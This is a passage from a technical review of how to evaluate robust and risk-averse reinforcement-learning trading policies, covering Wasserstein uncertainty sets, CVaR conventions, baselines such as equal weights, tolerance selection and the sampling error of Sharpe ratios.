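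The Sharpe ratio allows a fairer comparison because it doesn't change when every position is halved. At the recommended tolerances, the robust policy had the higher ratio in only one of the four falling-market comparisons. With the parametric set and no variance penalty, the robust policy lost 0.14 and the non-robust policy lost 0.38, but the non-robust policy's profits were about eight times as volatile. If its positions had been an eighth as large, the non-robust policy would have had about the same volatility as the robust one and lost only about 0.05. The robust policy lost less money because it held smaller positions, but those positions lost more relative to their volatility.

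The evidence for robustness is stronger in the volatile period, where the robust policy had the higher Sharpe ratio in all four comparisons and made a profit in three.

### Why the agents traded at all

The exact worst case for this problem suggests that the learned policies are not the ones the method describes. Let $a$ be the list of positions and $m$ the list of average daily returns under the reference model. Without a variance penalty, the worst average profit over a Wasserstein ball with tolerance $\varepsilon$ is

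$$a\cdot m - \varepsilon\,\|a\|_2,$$

which is negative for every position if $\|m\|_2$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Suppose each of the five stocks gains 0.1% a day on average, already about 29% a year. Then $\|m\|_2$ is 0.22%, less than a quarter of 1%, which is the smallest tolerance in the experiment. The best robust policy would be to hold nothing in all three periods. A variance penalty only strengthens this conclusion.

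At the largest tolerances the learned policies hold almost nothing, with total profits and losses below 0.03. At smaller tolerances they trade, probably because the algorithm searches for the worst model by random sampling. In each state it draws ten models from the set, estimates the result of each from eight simulated returns, and uses the lowest estimate. A model drawn at random is unlikely to move all five returns against the agent's positions.

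The small samples also add a penalty that does not depend on the tolerance. Even if all ten models were identical, the lowest of ten averages of eight draws would lie about 0.54 standard deviations below the true average. An agent trained this way avoids volatile portfolios whatever the radius of its set, so part of its caution may come from estimation noise.

### Setting the tolerance before the test

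Choosing the tolerance by its test performance makes the results look better than a real investor's would be. A rule that uses only training data avoids this. Hai, Loeper and Nam (2023), in *Data-driven Multiperiod Robust Mean-Variance Optimization*, choose the smallest Wasserstein ball that is likely, at a stated confidence level, to contain a distribution for which the truly best portfolio is optimal. They estimate the ball's radius and the other parameters from two years of daily returns on the 100 largest companies in the S&P 500, then test over the next eight years.

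Their method looks two days ahead and lets the second day's holdings depend on the first day's returns. The table shows annualised Sharpe ratios before trading costs.

| Start of the test | Equal weights | Markowitz, not robust | Robust, one period | Robust, two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2002 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| June 2004 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| June 2006 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.08 |
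| August 2008 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| June 2009 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.35 |

The two-period robust policy has the highest ratio in four of the five tests, and this remains true with a cost of 0.2% per trade. Its average return is lower than that of equal weights in those four tests, so its advantage comes from lower volatility. The test periods overlap heavily, so they provide less evidence than five independent tests would.

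The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from robustness, because Hai and colleagues include no two-period policy with a tolerance of zero. The closest comparison in the table is between the one-period robust policy and the non-robust Markowitz portfolio, which trades off mean against variance. The robust policy does better twice and worse three times.

Hsieh and Gan (2026), in *Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization*, use a larger set of assets, made up of 475 US stocks and a riskless asset. At the end of each month from December 2020 to November 2025, they use that month's daily returns to find the long-only portfolio with the highest worst-case expected log growth, then hold it for the following month. This gives 60 separate one-period problems, with no planning across months. With about 20 daily observations for 476 assets, the reference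 model is always badly estimated, so the experiment tests protection against estimation error as much as against a changing market.

| Policy | Total return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance 0.0001 | 477% | 45% | 0.93 |
| Tolerance 0.001 | 281% | 43% | 0.76 |
| Tolerance 0.01 | 364% | 29% | 1.11 |
| Tolerance 0.1 | 110% | 19% | 0.71 |
| Tolerance 1 | 81% | 16% | 0.63 |
| Not robust | 518% | 46% | 0.95 |
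| Equal weights, bought and held | 83% | 16% | 0.63 |

A tolerance of 0.01 gave the best Sharpe ratio, 1.11, but Hsieh and Gan did not choose it beforehand. They ran all five tolerances on the test data and describe the comparison as a sensitivity analysis, not a rule for choosing a tolerance. An investor who had picked a tolerance ten times smaller or larger would have done worse than with no robustness. The experiment also uses only stocks with complete price records up to the end of 2025, which nobody could have identified in 2020, and Hsieh and Gan say it does not test a strategy available at the time.

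In a separate simulation with ten assets and a known true distribution, Hsieh and Gan repeated the whole procedure 500 times for each sample size. As the tolerance rose, average growth first improved and then declined, while the share of runs in which the true growth was at least the calculated worst-case value kept rising. Past the point where average growth peaks, an investor therefore has to accept lower growth to make the worst-case value more reliable.

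### Learning the average return instead of assuming the worst

A policy with a fixed uncertainty set is as cautious after twenty good years as it was at the start. An investor could instead start with a prior over average returns and update it from prices. *Optimal Investment in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning* (Bäuerle and Mahayni, 2023) solves this problem for an investor who dislikes both risk and ambiguity, which here means uncertainty about the true average return. It uses one power utility function for the risk in prices and another for the ambiguity.

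They prove that such an investor behaves exactly like an ordinary learner with a different prior. If the investor dislikes ambiguity more than risk, the new prior shifts probability from good average returns to bad ones, and the shift is larger when the aversion is stronger. This is a milder form of robustness than planning for the worst case, because good average returns keep some probability and the investor can still learn that returns are good.

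However, they find that the value of learning is rather low, and a small example shows why. Suppose a stock with 30% volatility grows at either 2% or 10% a year, with equal probability, and cash earns no interest. An investor with logarithmic utility uses the expected growth of 6% and puts 67% of wealth in the stock. If the true growth rate is 10%, after a year in which the random shocks cancel out, the investor's probability of 10% growth has risen only from 50% to 50.9%, and the share in the stock to 67.5%. After 25 such years, the probability is 71% and the share is 85%, well short of the 111% that an investor who knew the true growth rate would hold. Over ten years, learning adds at most 0.08% a year to the expected growth of wealth compared with staying at 67%, while knowing the true growth rate from the start would add 0.89% a year.

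A worst-case investor in the same market assumes 2% growth and holds 22% of its wealth in the risky asset. If the true growth is 10%, this investor earns about 2.7 percentage points a year less than the learner's starting portfolio. If the true growth is 2%, it earns 0.9 points more. Most of the difference between the two investors comes from their starting portfolios.

Bäuerle and Mahayni show that the two approaches can start with the same allocation when the horizon is long. As the horizon grows, an investor who is more risk-averse than the logarithmic one initially holds the share that suits the worst possible average return, whatever its probability. An investor who is less risk-averse than the logarithmic one initially holds the share that suits the best possible average return. Investors who must commit to a schedule in advance and can't learn start with the same shares, which is why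 learning adds little at long horizons. It also adds little at short horizons, because there is too little time to learn much.

Blanchet and colleagues place a single uncertainty set around the prior, so the worst case is one bad prior at the start and the investor still learns from prices. With equal tolerances, this gave less pessimistic portfolios than a rectangular set on both simulated and real data. They set the tolerance from past data, using a rule similar to that of Hai and colleagues.

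This approach makes the robust layer time-inconsistent, so the investor has to commit to the initial plan. The prior is also hard to build. Blanchet and colleagues split past data into windows of days or weeks and treat the average return in each as one draw from the prior. For a stock with 30% volatility, the annualized average return over one week has a standard error of 216 percentage points, so most of the spread in such a prior is noise. They report that correcting for this noise made little difference, and they rely on the uncertainty set to account for the rest.

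## Comparing risk-averse policies fairly

In the falling markets of the previous section, robust agents lost less money than non-robust ones mainly because they held smaller positions, so the comparison could not show whether their policies were better. Many published comparisons have similar flaws. Researchers can fix most of these flaws through decisions they make before running the test, without a new algorithm.

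### Less risk can just mean more cash

Suppose an investor puts a share $a$ of wealth into a portfolio with return $R$ and leaves the rest in cash at zero interest. The total return is $aR$, so the mean and the CVaR are both multiplied by $a$. Portfolio A from the first section has a mean of 2 and a CVaR of 9 for the worst 20% of outcomes. Putting half the wealth in A and half in cash gives a mean of 1 and a CVaR of 4.5. A method can therefore lower CVaR just by holding more cash, so a lower CVaR alone doesn't show that the method is better.

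For example, a non-robust policy has a mean return of 8% and a CVaR (the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes) of 20%, while a robust policy has a mean return of 5% and a CVaR of 14%. An investor who puts 70% in the non-robust policy and 30% in cash that earns nothing also has a CVaR of 14%, but a mean return of 5.6%. The robust policy is therefore worse at equal risk.

The same method works over many periods if the investor splits the money between cash and the policy once, at the start. As long as the policy's weights do not depend on the amount invested, the final profit is exactly proportional to the policy's share. If cash pays interest, the argument applies to returns above the interest rate.

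One remedy is to add cash to the policies until they match on a single risk measure, then compare their mean returns. The researcher should set the cash shares in the reference market and keep them fixed in the shifted ones, because an investor can't know in advance how risky a policy will be in a market nobody has modelled. It is safer to add cash to the riskier policies than to raise the risk of the others, which requires borrowing that many experiments rule out.

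The other remedy is to compare whole frontiers, which is necessary when the experiment does not include cash as an asset. Spooner and Savani plotted such a frontier for their own method, with one policy for each of many risk thresholds. Plotting a second method's frontier on the same axes would show which method is better. If the two frontiers cross, the better method depends on how much risk the investor accepts.

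### Scoring a policy on a goal it never had

Coache and Jaimungal trained their agents on a robust nested CVaR and then plotted the distribution of total profit and loss. The agents were not trained to improve the left tail of that distribution, which is where a reader naturally looks. Ranking static and nested agents by the CVaR of final wealth has the same problem and favors the static agent, as in Zhang and Godin's one-year hedging test.

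The right score depends on the question. To find out whether an algorithm optimises well, the researcher should score it on its own training criterion, preferably against an exact solution. To find out whether it helps an investor, the researcher should use the investor's criterion, which is the CVaR of final wealth for someone who will keep to one plan and a nested risk measure for someone who decides afresh at every date.

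An agent trained on one criterion can still do well on another if the researcher retunes it. In the 12-month market of Coache and colleagues, a portfolio with 80%, 15% and 5% in the three assets has a static CVaR of about 6% and a nested CVaR of 27%, both at the worst 10% of outcomes. If the nested measure instead averages the worst 70% of outcomes each month, it also comes to about 6%. Nested and static agents that are both set to the worst 10% therefore differ greatly in how cautious they are. A fair comparison would train nested agents at several monthly levels, choose among them by the investor's score on validation data, and then compare the best one with the static agent.

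### What "CVaR 0.1" means

The two ways of labelling CVaR described in the first section matter most when comparing results across papers. Coache and Jaimungal use the subscript 0.1 for the average of the worst 90% of costs, so 0.2 is stricter than 0.1. Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, use 0.1 for the worst 10%, so 0.2 is milder. Pflug and colleagues follow the first convention but expect levels close to 1.

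For a normally distributed result, the CVaR of the worst 10% is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations, and the CVaR of the worst 90% is the mean minus 0.195 standard deviations. Mistaking one for the other therefore changes the penalty on standard deviation by a factor of nine. Besides naming the share in words, a researcher can report the measure's value for a standard normal loss next to the definition and use it to test the code.

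### Risk settings that do not order behaviour

Even a correctly understood setting may not have the effect its name suggests. Hêche and colleagues trained agents to trade natural gas futures (contracts to buy or sell gas at a fixed price on a later date) at the Dutch TTF hub. Each episode lasted five trading days, and an agent could buy or sell up to three contracts a day and hold at most ten in either direction. The data covered 2017 to 2022, and each of the four experiments had its own 90-day test period.

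All three algorithms learn a distribution of rewards. C51 learns the probabilities of 51 fixed values, QR-DQN learns a fixed set of quantiles, and IQN learns the quantile at any requested level. Each picks the action with the highest CVaR. The risk score is the number of states in which an agent held at least seven contracts while recent volatility was above a threshold, as a percentage of the number for an agent that always holds ten. Profit is the number of contracts times the price change in euros per megawatt-hour, without trading costs. The table gives averages over the four tests, with risky states first and profit second.

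| Share of worst outcomes averaged | C51 | QR-DQN | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain mean) | 42.8% / 882 | 50.1% / 681 | 60.7% / 666 |
| 90% | 36.0% / 596 | 57.3% / 752 | 58.3% / 757 |
| 70% | 31.6% / 777 | 66.8% / 873 | 44.8% / 684 |
| 50% | 22.3% / 398 | 66.8% / 688 | 31.8% / 357 |
| 30% | 34.6% / 242 | 60.4% / 934 | 12.9% / 266 |
| 10% | 13.9% / 143 | 64.1% / 671 | 21.4% / 209 |

C51 took nearly the same risk on average at the 30% level as at the 90% level, but earned less than half as much. The two agents also behaved in opposite ways in the second and fourth tests. The 90% agent was in risky states 53% of the time in the second test and 0% in the fourth, while the 30% agent was in them 0% of the time in the second and 48% in the fourth. Every risk-averse version of QR-DQN took more risk than the version that ignores risk. IQN came closest to ordering its agents' risk by level, but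 at the 10% level it made zero profit and had no risky states in three of the tests. In the remaining test, it was in risky states 86% of the time, the highest share of any agent in the study.

One possible cause is that Hêche and colleagues tuned the risk-averse agents' settings, such as network size and learning rate, at the 70% level and reused them at all other levels. The agents also maximised the CVaR of a reward that divides each price change by recent volatility, whereas the risk score counts large positions.

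Hêche and colleagues conclude that C51 and IQN allow a trader to adjust risk aversion. By the cash argument, a trader could do this much more simply by scaling down a risk-neutral agent's positions. If a trader multiplied every position of the plain IQN agent by 0.6, the agent would never hold more than six contracts, so it would have no risky states. Its average profit would be 0.6 × 666, or about 400, which is more than IQN earned at the 50%, 30% or 10% level. The same scaling of plain C51 gives 529, more than C51 earned at those three levels. Futures trade in whole contracts, so the trader would need a larger account to scale exactly. The risk score is crude, since it would fall to zero even though scaling by 0.6 cuts the real risk by only 40%. CVaR training may still be useful, since C51 at the 70% level earned 777 with fewer risky states than the plain version, but the table should include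 the scaled risk-neutral agent.

Researchers should therefore order policies by the risk they take in the reference market and treat the training level as a setting to tune. Sharing a training level is neither necessary nor sufficient for two policies to be comparable.

### Three baselines

A robust policy can outperform a poorly chosen baseline for reasons unrelated to robustness. Comparing it with three baselines rules out the most likely of these reasons.

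Comparing a robust policy with a non-robust one whose risk aversion has been retuned tests whether the robust policy's advantage comes only from greater caution. For normally distributed costs, even the largest tolerance in Coache and Jaimungal's set raises the penalty on volatility by less than switching from averaging the worst 90% of outcomes to averaging the worst 80%. Researchers who compare the robust agent only with a non-robust agent at the same CVaR level may therefore credit robustness with an effect that a slightly stricter level would have produced. They should train the non-robust agent at several levels and tune it as much as the robust one.

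A robust method may do well merely because its worst case makes the estimated average returns irrelevant. Comparing it with the minimum-variance portfolio can rule out this explanation, because that portfolio also ignores average returns and depends only on variances and correlations. *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) names error in the estimated average return as one reason that mean-variance strategies perform badly on new data, and points out that strategies based only on variances avoid it.

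Comparing a learned policy with an equal-weight portfolio shows whether its gains go beyond those of diversification alone. This baseline matters especially for robust methods, because some uncertainty sets push the best portfolio towards equal weights as the tolerance grows. If a policy ends up close to equal weights after a day of training, it has to show some advantage over that portfolio, which needs no data.

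### How hard equal weights are to beat

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested 14 portfolio models on seven sets of monthly returns. None was consistently better than equal weights in Sharpe ratio, turnover or certainty-equivalent return, which is the riskless return an investor would accept instead of the strategy. Their 2006 draft, *1/N*, describes the design in detail, although some results changed before publication. Each month, they estimated a model's inputs from the previous 60 or 120 months and held the resulting portfolio for one month. Most of the assets were themselves portfolios, such as industry sectors or country indices.

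The draft lists monthly Sharpe ratios for the mean-variance portfolio with perfect hindsight, the same portfolio estimated from past data, and equal weights.

| Data | Mean-variance, with hindsight | Mean-variance, on new data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten sectors of the S&P 500 and the US market | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| Eight countries and a world index | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| 20 portfolios sorted by company size and value, and four factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

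With hindsight, optimising would have doubled or tripled the ratio in two of these cases, but on new data it lost all of that gain and more. Small estimation errors can cause such losses. For example, if two assets both have a true average return of 8%, a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.99, the best portfolio is half of each. But if the investor estimates the first average at 9%, the formula puts 635% of wealth in the first asset and −535% in the second, because the high correlation makes the one-point error look like a nearly riskless profit.

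The design makes this worse by rescaling the risky weights to add up to one. For example, raw weights of 50% and −49% add up to only 1%, so they become 5,000% and −4,900%. In the draft's data, some mean-variance positions exceeded a thousand times the investor's wealth. The researchers report similar qualitative results when the investor may hold a riskless asset, so rescaling does not fully explain the problem.

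The 2009 paper also derives how much data the mean-variance portfolio needs before it can be expected to beat equal weights. With figures typical of US shares, it needs about 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. According to the draft, error in the estimated average returns accounts for much more of this than error in the covariances. Optimised portfolios have a better chance when the estimation window is long, the assets are few, and the true best portfolio is far better than equal weights.

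The best model in DeMiguel and colleagues' draft was the minimum-variance portfolio without short selling, but its Sharpe ratio was not significantly better than that of equal weights on most of the data. The 14 models also included a robust portfolio, a weighted average of the mean-variance and minimum-variance portfolios. DeMiguel and colleagues give no separate results for it because they argue that its performance must lie between those of its two parts. But the Sharpe ratio of a mix can be higher than that of either part. If two uncorrelated portfolios have equal volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 0.15 each, an even mix of them has a ratio of 0.21. The draft therefore provides little evidence about this robust portfolio. DeMiguel and colleagues use equal weights as a hurdle for other methods, not as a recommended strategy, and that is the right use here too.

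Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the experiment with data up to 2023 and a trading cost of 0.5%. They added the equal-risk portfolio, in which every asset contributes the same amount to total volatility. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios with a 120-month window.

| Data | Equal weights | Mean-variance | Minimum variance, no short selling | Equal risk |
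|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 sectors | 0.219 | 0.140 | 0.191 | 0.219 |
| Industries | 0.221 | 0.065 | 0.239 | 0.231 |
| Countries | 0.092 | 0.044 | 0.125 | 0.096 |
| Three factor portfolios | 0.152 | 0.124 | 0.073 | 0.125 |
| Size and value portfolios, one factor | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.220 | 0.196 |
| Size and value portfolios, four factors | 0.194 | 0.422 | 0.143 | 0.237 |

Again, no strategy won everywhere. But the 12 strategies other than equal risk had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in 19 of 72 comparisons, against 5 in the original paper. At the 10% significance level used, chance alone could produce about 7 wins. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the change to the more volatile markets of recent years. Four of their six data sets start in 1982, so they overlap with the original samples, which ended in 2004.

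The mean-variance column is somewhat suspect. On the last data set, the reported turnover is 7.2 times wealth per month, which would cost 3.6% of wealth a month at a transaction cost of 0.5%. To reach the reported results after that cost, the strategy would have had to earn about 4% a month before costs, with monthly volatility under 1%.

With a window that grows to include all past data, the mean-variance portfolio significantly beat equal weights on three of the six data sets with far less than 250 years of data, though the same doubt about costs applies. Equal weights are thus a demanding but beatable baseline, and beating them on a single data set is a fairly weak test of a learned policy. The policy should also be compared with the minimum-variance and equal-risk portfolios, which did better than equal weights on several data sets without estimating average returns.

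### Choosing the tolerance before the test

Two experiments in the previous section compared several tolerances on the test data and then highlighted the best one. The best of several noisy results overstates true performance on average, even if the tolerances are equally good. Over five years, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.45. If five tolerances had the same true ratio and their estimates had a correlation of 0.8, luck alone would put the best about 0.23 above the average of the five. In Hsieh and Gan's five-year test, the gap between the best tolerance and the average was 0.28.

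The standard remedy is to split the data in time. The researcher trains one policy for each candidate tolerance on the earliest period, runs them all on a later validation period, and selects one using a rule written down beforehand. The selected policy then runs once on the latest period. Every competing method must follow the same procedure with the same number of candidates, including the non-robust policy, whose candidates are risk levels. Otherwise, the method with the most candidates has an advantage.

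If a robust method's tolerance is chosen on a single validation period that resembles the training period, the best tolerance is close to zero, which removes the protection that the test is meant to measure. A simulator allows a better design, with several deliberately shifted validation markets. Coache and Jaimungal propose picking the tolerance on a designed test market, which is in effect a validation market. Because the tolerance was fitted to that market, good results there are no evidence of protection elsewhere. The final test needs markets that were not used to choose the tolerance.

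The gas study has the same gap, because Hêche and colleagues describe only training and test periods. Its results also show that good performance in one test period may not carry over to another. QR-DQN at the 70% level earned the most in the first test, 1,659, but lost money in the second.

### A comparison specified in full

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a robust policy leaves an investor better off than a non-robust policy of equal risk when the simulator is wrong. The researcher fixes the following before training anything:

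- The reference market has three assets with average yearly returns of 3%, 6% and 9%, volatilities of 6%, 12% and 18%, and correlations of 0.2. Cash earns nothing. The agent trades monthly for a year, without costs, short selling or borrowing.
- The scores are the average profit at the end of the year and the CVaR of the worst 10% of final results. This investor will not revise the plan during the year.
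- The candidates are a non-robust policy, a robust policy that allows for errors in the average returns, the minimum-variance portfolio and equal weights.
- The robust policy maximises the worst average return for its volatility. The tolerance is the straight-line distance between the true and the estimated averages, and the researcher tries 1.5, 3 and 6 percentage points.
- Cash brings every policy to a CVaR of 5% of starting wealth in the reference market, and the cash share then stays the same in every other market.
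- In the validation market, all average returns are 2.5 points lower. The tolerance with the highest average profit there wins.
- The test markets are the reference, one with average returns 4 points lower, one with volatilities 50% higher, and one with correlations of 0.8.
- The robust method succeeds only if it beats all three baselines in the shifted markets by more than the sampling error.

If the weights are constant and yearly returns are normally distributed, the result can be calculated without any learning, which gives a benchmark for the learned policies. In the validation market, the average profit is 1.76% of wealth at a tolerance of zero, 1.91% at 1.5 points, 1.94% at 3 points and 1.93% at 6 points, so the rule picks 3 points by a small margin. The table shows the test results as percentages of starting wealth.

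| Portfolio | Share in cash | Average profit, reference | Average profit, lower returns | CVaR, lower returns | CVaR, higher volatility | CVaR, higher correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not robust | 27 | 3.58 | 0.66 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 8.1 |
| Robust, 3 points | 45 | 3.32 | 1.11 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Equal weights | 45 | 3.31 | 1.10 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Minimum variance | 23 | 2.76 | −0.33 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 6.5 |

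Compared with the non-robust policy, the robust policy gives up about a quarter of a point in the reference market, gains almost half a point when average returns are lower, and has a lower CVaR in every shifted market. These results favor robustness only if the non-robust policy is the sole baseline. The robust policy holds 31%, 36% and 32% of its risky money in the three assets, close to equal weights, which do just as well without a model, a tolerance or a validation market. The method therefore fails in this market by the rule fixed in advance.

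In the table, the robust mix without cash has an average profit of 6.0% and a CVaR of 9.1%, compared with 4.9% and 6.9% for the non-robust mix, so without matching the robust mix would look more aggressive. Because returns here are normal and cash is available, changing the non-robust investor's risk aversion changes only the cash share, so matching has the same effect as retuning that risk aversion. In a market with fat tails or without cash, the researcher would have to retrain the non-robust policy at several risk levels.

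The published results should then include:

- the average profit and the CVaR of the worst 10% for every policy in every market, both before and after matching;
- the validation score of every tolerance and risk level that the researcher tried, including the ones that lost;
- the cash share and the average weights of each policy, next to the calculated weights;
- the training criterion's own value for each learned policy, if it differs from the scores above;
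- the probability of the shifted market at which the robust policy starts to earn more on average than the non-robust one, which is about 36% for the lower returns in the table;
- the spread of all these figures over repeated training runs and simulated markets.

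## Sampling error, random seeds and trading costs

Even a comparison that fixes all these choices in advance relies on a limited number of market outcomes, and very few of them provide information about tail risk.

### How little a price history says about the tail

A year has about 252 daily returns, so the worst 5% is about 13 days. Testing an agent that plans over six months requires six-month results, and ten years of prices contain only 20 that don't overlap, so the worst 10% is two results.

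For $n$ independent results, the standard error of an estimated CVaR of the worst share $q$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(L \mid \text{worst share } q) + (1-q)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}-\mathrm{VaR})^2}{n\,q}}.$$

The first term measures the spread of losses $L$ inside the tail, and the second comes from not knowing exactly where the tail begins. For normally distributed results with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula gives a standard error of $1.93\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ for CVaR over the worst 10%, compared with $\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the mean. CVaR therefore needs 3.7 times as many observations for the same precision.

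Suppose a portfolio gains 8% a year on average with a volatility of 20%. Over six months, its true CVaR for the worst 10% of outcomes is a loss of 20.8%. An estimate from 20 half-years has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. It also averages only 19.2%, because the two worst of 20 results tend to be milder than the true worst tenth. Halving the standard error would take 40 years of prices instead of 10.

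Daily data give more observations, but real returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution. With a daily volatility of 1% and one year of data, the CVaR of the worst 5% of days is 2.06% with a standard error of 0.16 points if returns are normal. If they follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model for fat tails, the CVaR is 2.26% with a standard error of 0.35 points. Bad days also cluster, so the 13 worst days of the year may come from only two or three episodes. Converting a daily CVaR to a six-month one also requires a model of how returns depend on earlier returns.

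Rolling windows add little independent information about the tail because they overlap. Ten years contain 2,395 different six-month windows, and the worst 10% is only about 240 of them. One crash day falls inside as many as 126 windows, so a single crash can account for more than half of the apparent tail.

### What simulation and the bootstrap can add

A simulator removes almost all of this sampling error. With 100,000 simulated half-years, the standard error in the same example drops from 6 points to 0.09. But the result is precise only for the simulated market. Coache and Jaimungal's simulator, for example, is fitted to about fifteen months of prices. Over that period, the average yearly return of an asset with 20% volatility has a standard error of 18 points. An error of that size shifts every six-month result, including the CVaR, by about 9 points, a hundred times the simulation error.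 Running more paths cannot reduce it, but a researcher can show it by refitting the simulator to many resampled price histories and testing the policy in each refitted version.

The bootstrap estimates sampling error from the return history. It draws returns from the data with replacement until the new sample is as long as the original, recalculates the metric, and repeats this thousands of times. The standard deviation of the recalculated values estimates the standard error. Volatile days tend to cluster, and drawing days one at a time would break up the clusters, so the researcher draws blocks of consecutive days, perhaps a month at a time. To compare two policies, the researcher uses the same blocks for both, so that they face the same market moves.

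Short blocks break up slow market cycles, but long blocks leave few to resample, since ten years of data contain only 20 six-month blocks. No block length can produce a crash that the history lacks, and a resample of 20 half-years leaves out the worst one 36% of the time. Learned policies are harder to evaluate this way because their portfolio weights depend on past prices. Resampling a policy's recorded returns keeps the actions it took on the real path, whereas resampling prices requires running the policy again on each new path.

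### The error of a Sharpe ratio

Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived the sampling distribution of the Sharpe ratio. If returns are independent and normal, with $q$ returns a year and $y$ years of data, the standard error of an annual ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \mathrm{SR}^2/(2q)}{y}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt y}.$$

With daily returns, the second term in the numerator is negligible, so the error falls only with more years of data, as it does for the average return. The error is 1 after one year and 0.5 after four.

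An estimated ratio of 0.5 needs $(1.96/0.5)^2$, or about 15, years of test data to lie 1.96 standard errors above zero, the usual 5% threshold. With 15 years of data, a strategy whose true ratio is 0.5 would reach that threshold only half the time. Reaching it 80% of the time takes about 31 years.

Telling two good policies apart is harder still. If their returns have a correlation of $c$, the difference between their ratios over $y$ years has an error of about $\sqrt{2(1-c)/y}$. For two policies with ratios of 0.5 and 0.6 and a correlation of 0.9, the difference reaches the 5% threshold only after 77 years.

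Lo shows that when returns are correlated over time, multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 does not generally give the annual ratio. If each month's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous month's, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of five with each additional month, this method overstates the annual ratio by 20%, which makes a smoothly rising strategy look better than it is.

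Published tests are often far too short to estimate a Sharpe ratio precisely. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 75 papers that test trading systems built on language models. The median test lasts 12 months, which gives an annualised Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1. Thirteen papers state a Sharpe ratio for their method in the abstract or conclusion, with a median of 2.0. In a 12-month test, that is about two standard errors above zero, before allowing for any strategies the researchers tried and dropped.

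### The best of many worthless strategies

The more candidates a researcher compares, the more luck adds to the best result. For $N$ strategies without any skill, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, approximate the expected best Sharpe ratio as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt y}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac1N\Big) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{1}{N e}\Big)\right],$$

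where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, $e \approx 2.718$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching value of a standard normal variable. Ten worthless strategies tested over one year give an expected best ratio of 1.57. With five years of data, 45 independent trials are enough to produce a ratio of 1 from nothing. Bailey and colleagues point out that holding out a test period does not solve the problem, because the hold-out method takes no account of how many strategies the researcher tried.

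The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, introduced, corrects for the search and for returns that are not normal. It replaces the usual comparison with zero by a comparison with the best ratio that luck would produce:

$$\mathrm{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{\mathrm{SR}} - \mathrm{SR}_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma_3\,\widehat{\mathrm{SR}} + \frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\,\widehat{\mathrm{SR}}^2}}\right).$$

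Here $\widehat{\mathrm{SR}}$ is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily data), $T$ is the number of returns, and $\gamma_3$ and $\gamma_4$ are the skewness and kurtosis of those returns, which measure lopsidedness and fat tails. The threshold $\mathrm{SR}_0$ is the expression in brackets above multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all trials. The result is a confidence level between 0 and 1.

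For example, a researcher tests 20 policies, with five tolerances at each of four CVaR levels, on five years of daily returns. The best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0, which is 2.24 standard errors above zero, or a confidence of 98.7%. But if the 20 policies are independent and their true Sharpe ratios are zero, their measured ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45, and the expected best is 0.85. The best policy is only 0.15 above that, so its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.63. It would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 to bring the deflated ratio to 0.95. Skewness and fat tails hardly matter in this case, since a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10 change the denominator of the test statistic by less than 4%.

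Policies that differ only in their tolerance usually hold similar portfolios, so assuming their returns are independent is too strict. If the 20 policies' returns have a correlation of 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.38 and the deflated ratio rises to 0.92.

The correction works only if the researcher counts every trial, including the abandoned ones. In Zhang's audit, 23 of the 75 papers report a number of trials, but 13 of those 23 count only repeated runs of one configuration under different random seeds. Such runs measure training noise, and they amount to a search only when the researcher reports the best of them.

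### One algorithm, one hundred results

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines the initial weights of the neural network and the noise the agent adds to its actions. Rawat describes two influential studies from outside finance. In 2018 Henderson and colleagues trained five algorithms on simulated control tasks, changing only the seed, and found that the learning curves of different seeds did not overlap. Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that, on a benchmark of Atari games, comparing the averages of five runs per task gives a false improvement more than half the time.

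Financial results vary at least as much. Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, trained one portfolio agent 100 times with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Every day the agent picks 15 of 103 Taiwanese shares. Over the test period, from January 2025 to July 2026, buying all 103 in equal amounts and holding them returned 240%. The median model returned 190% after costs, and 29 of the 100 beat buy-and-hold. Two models returned 1,128% and 2,222%.

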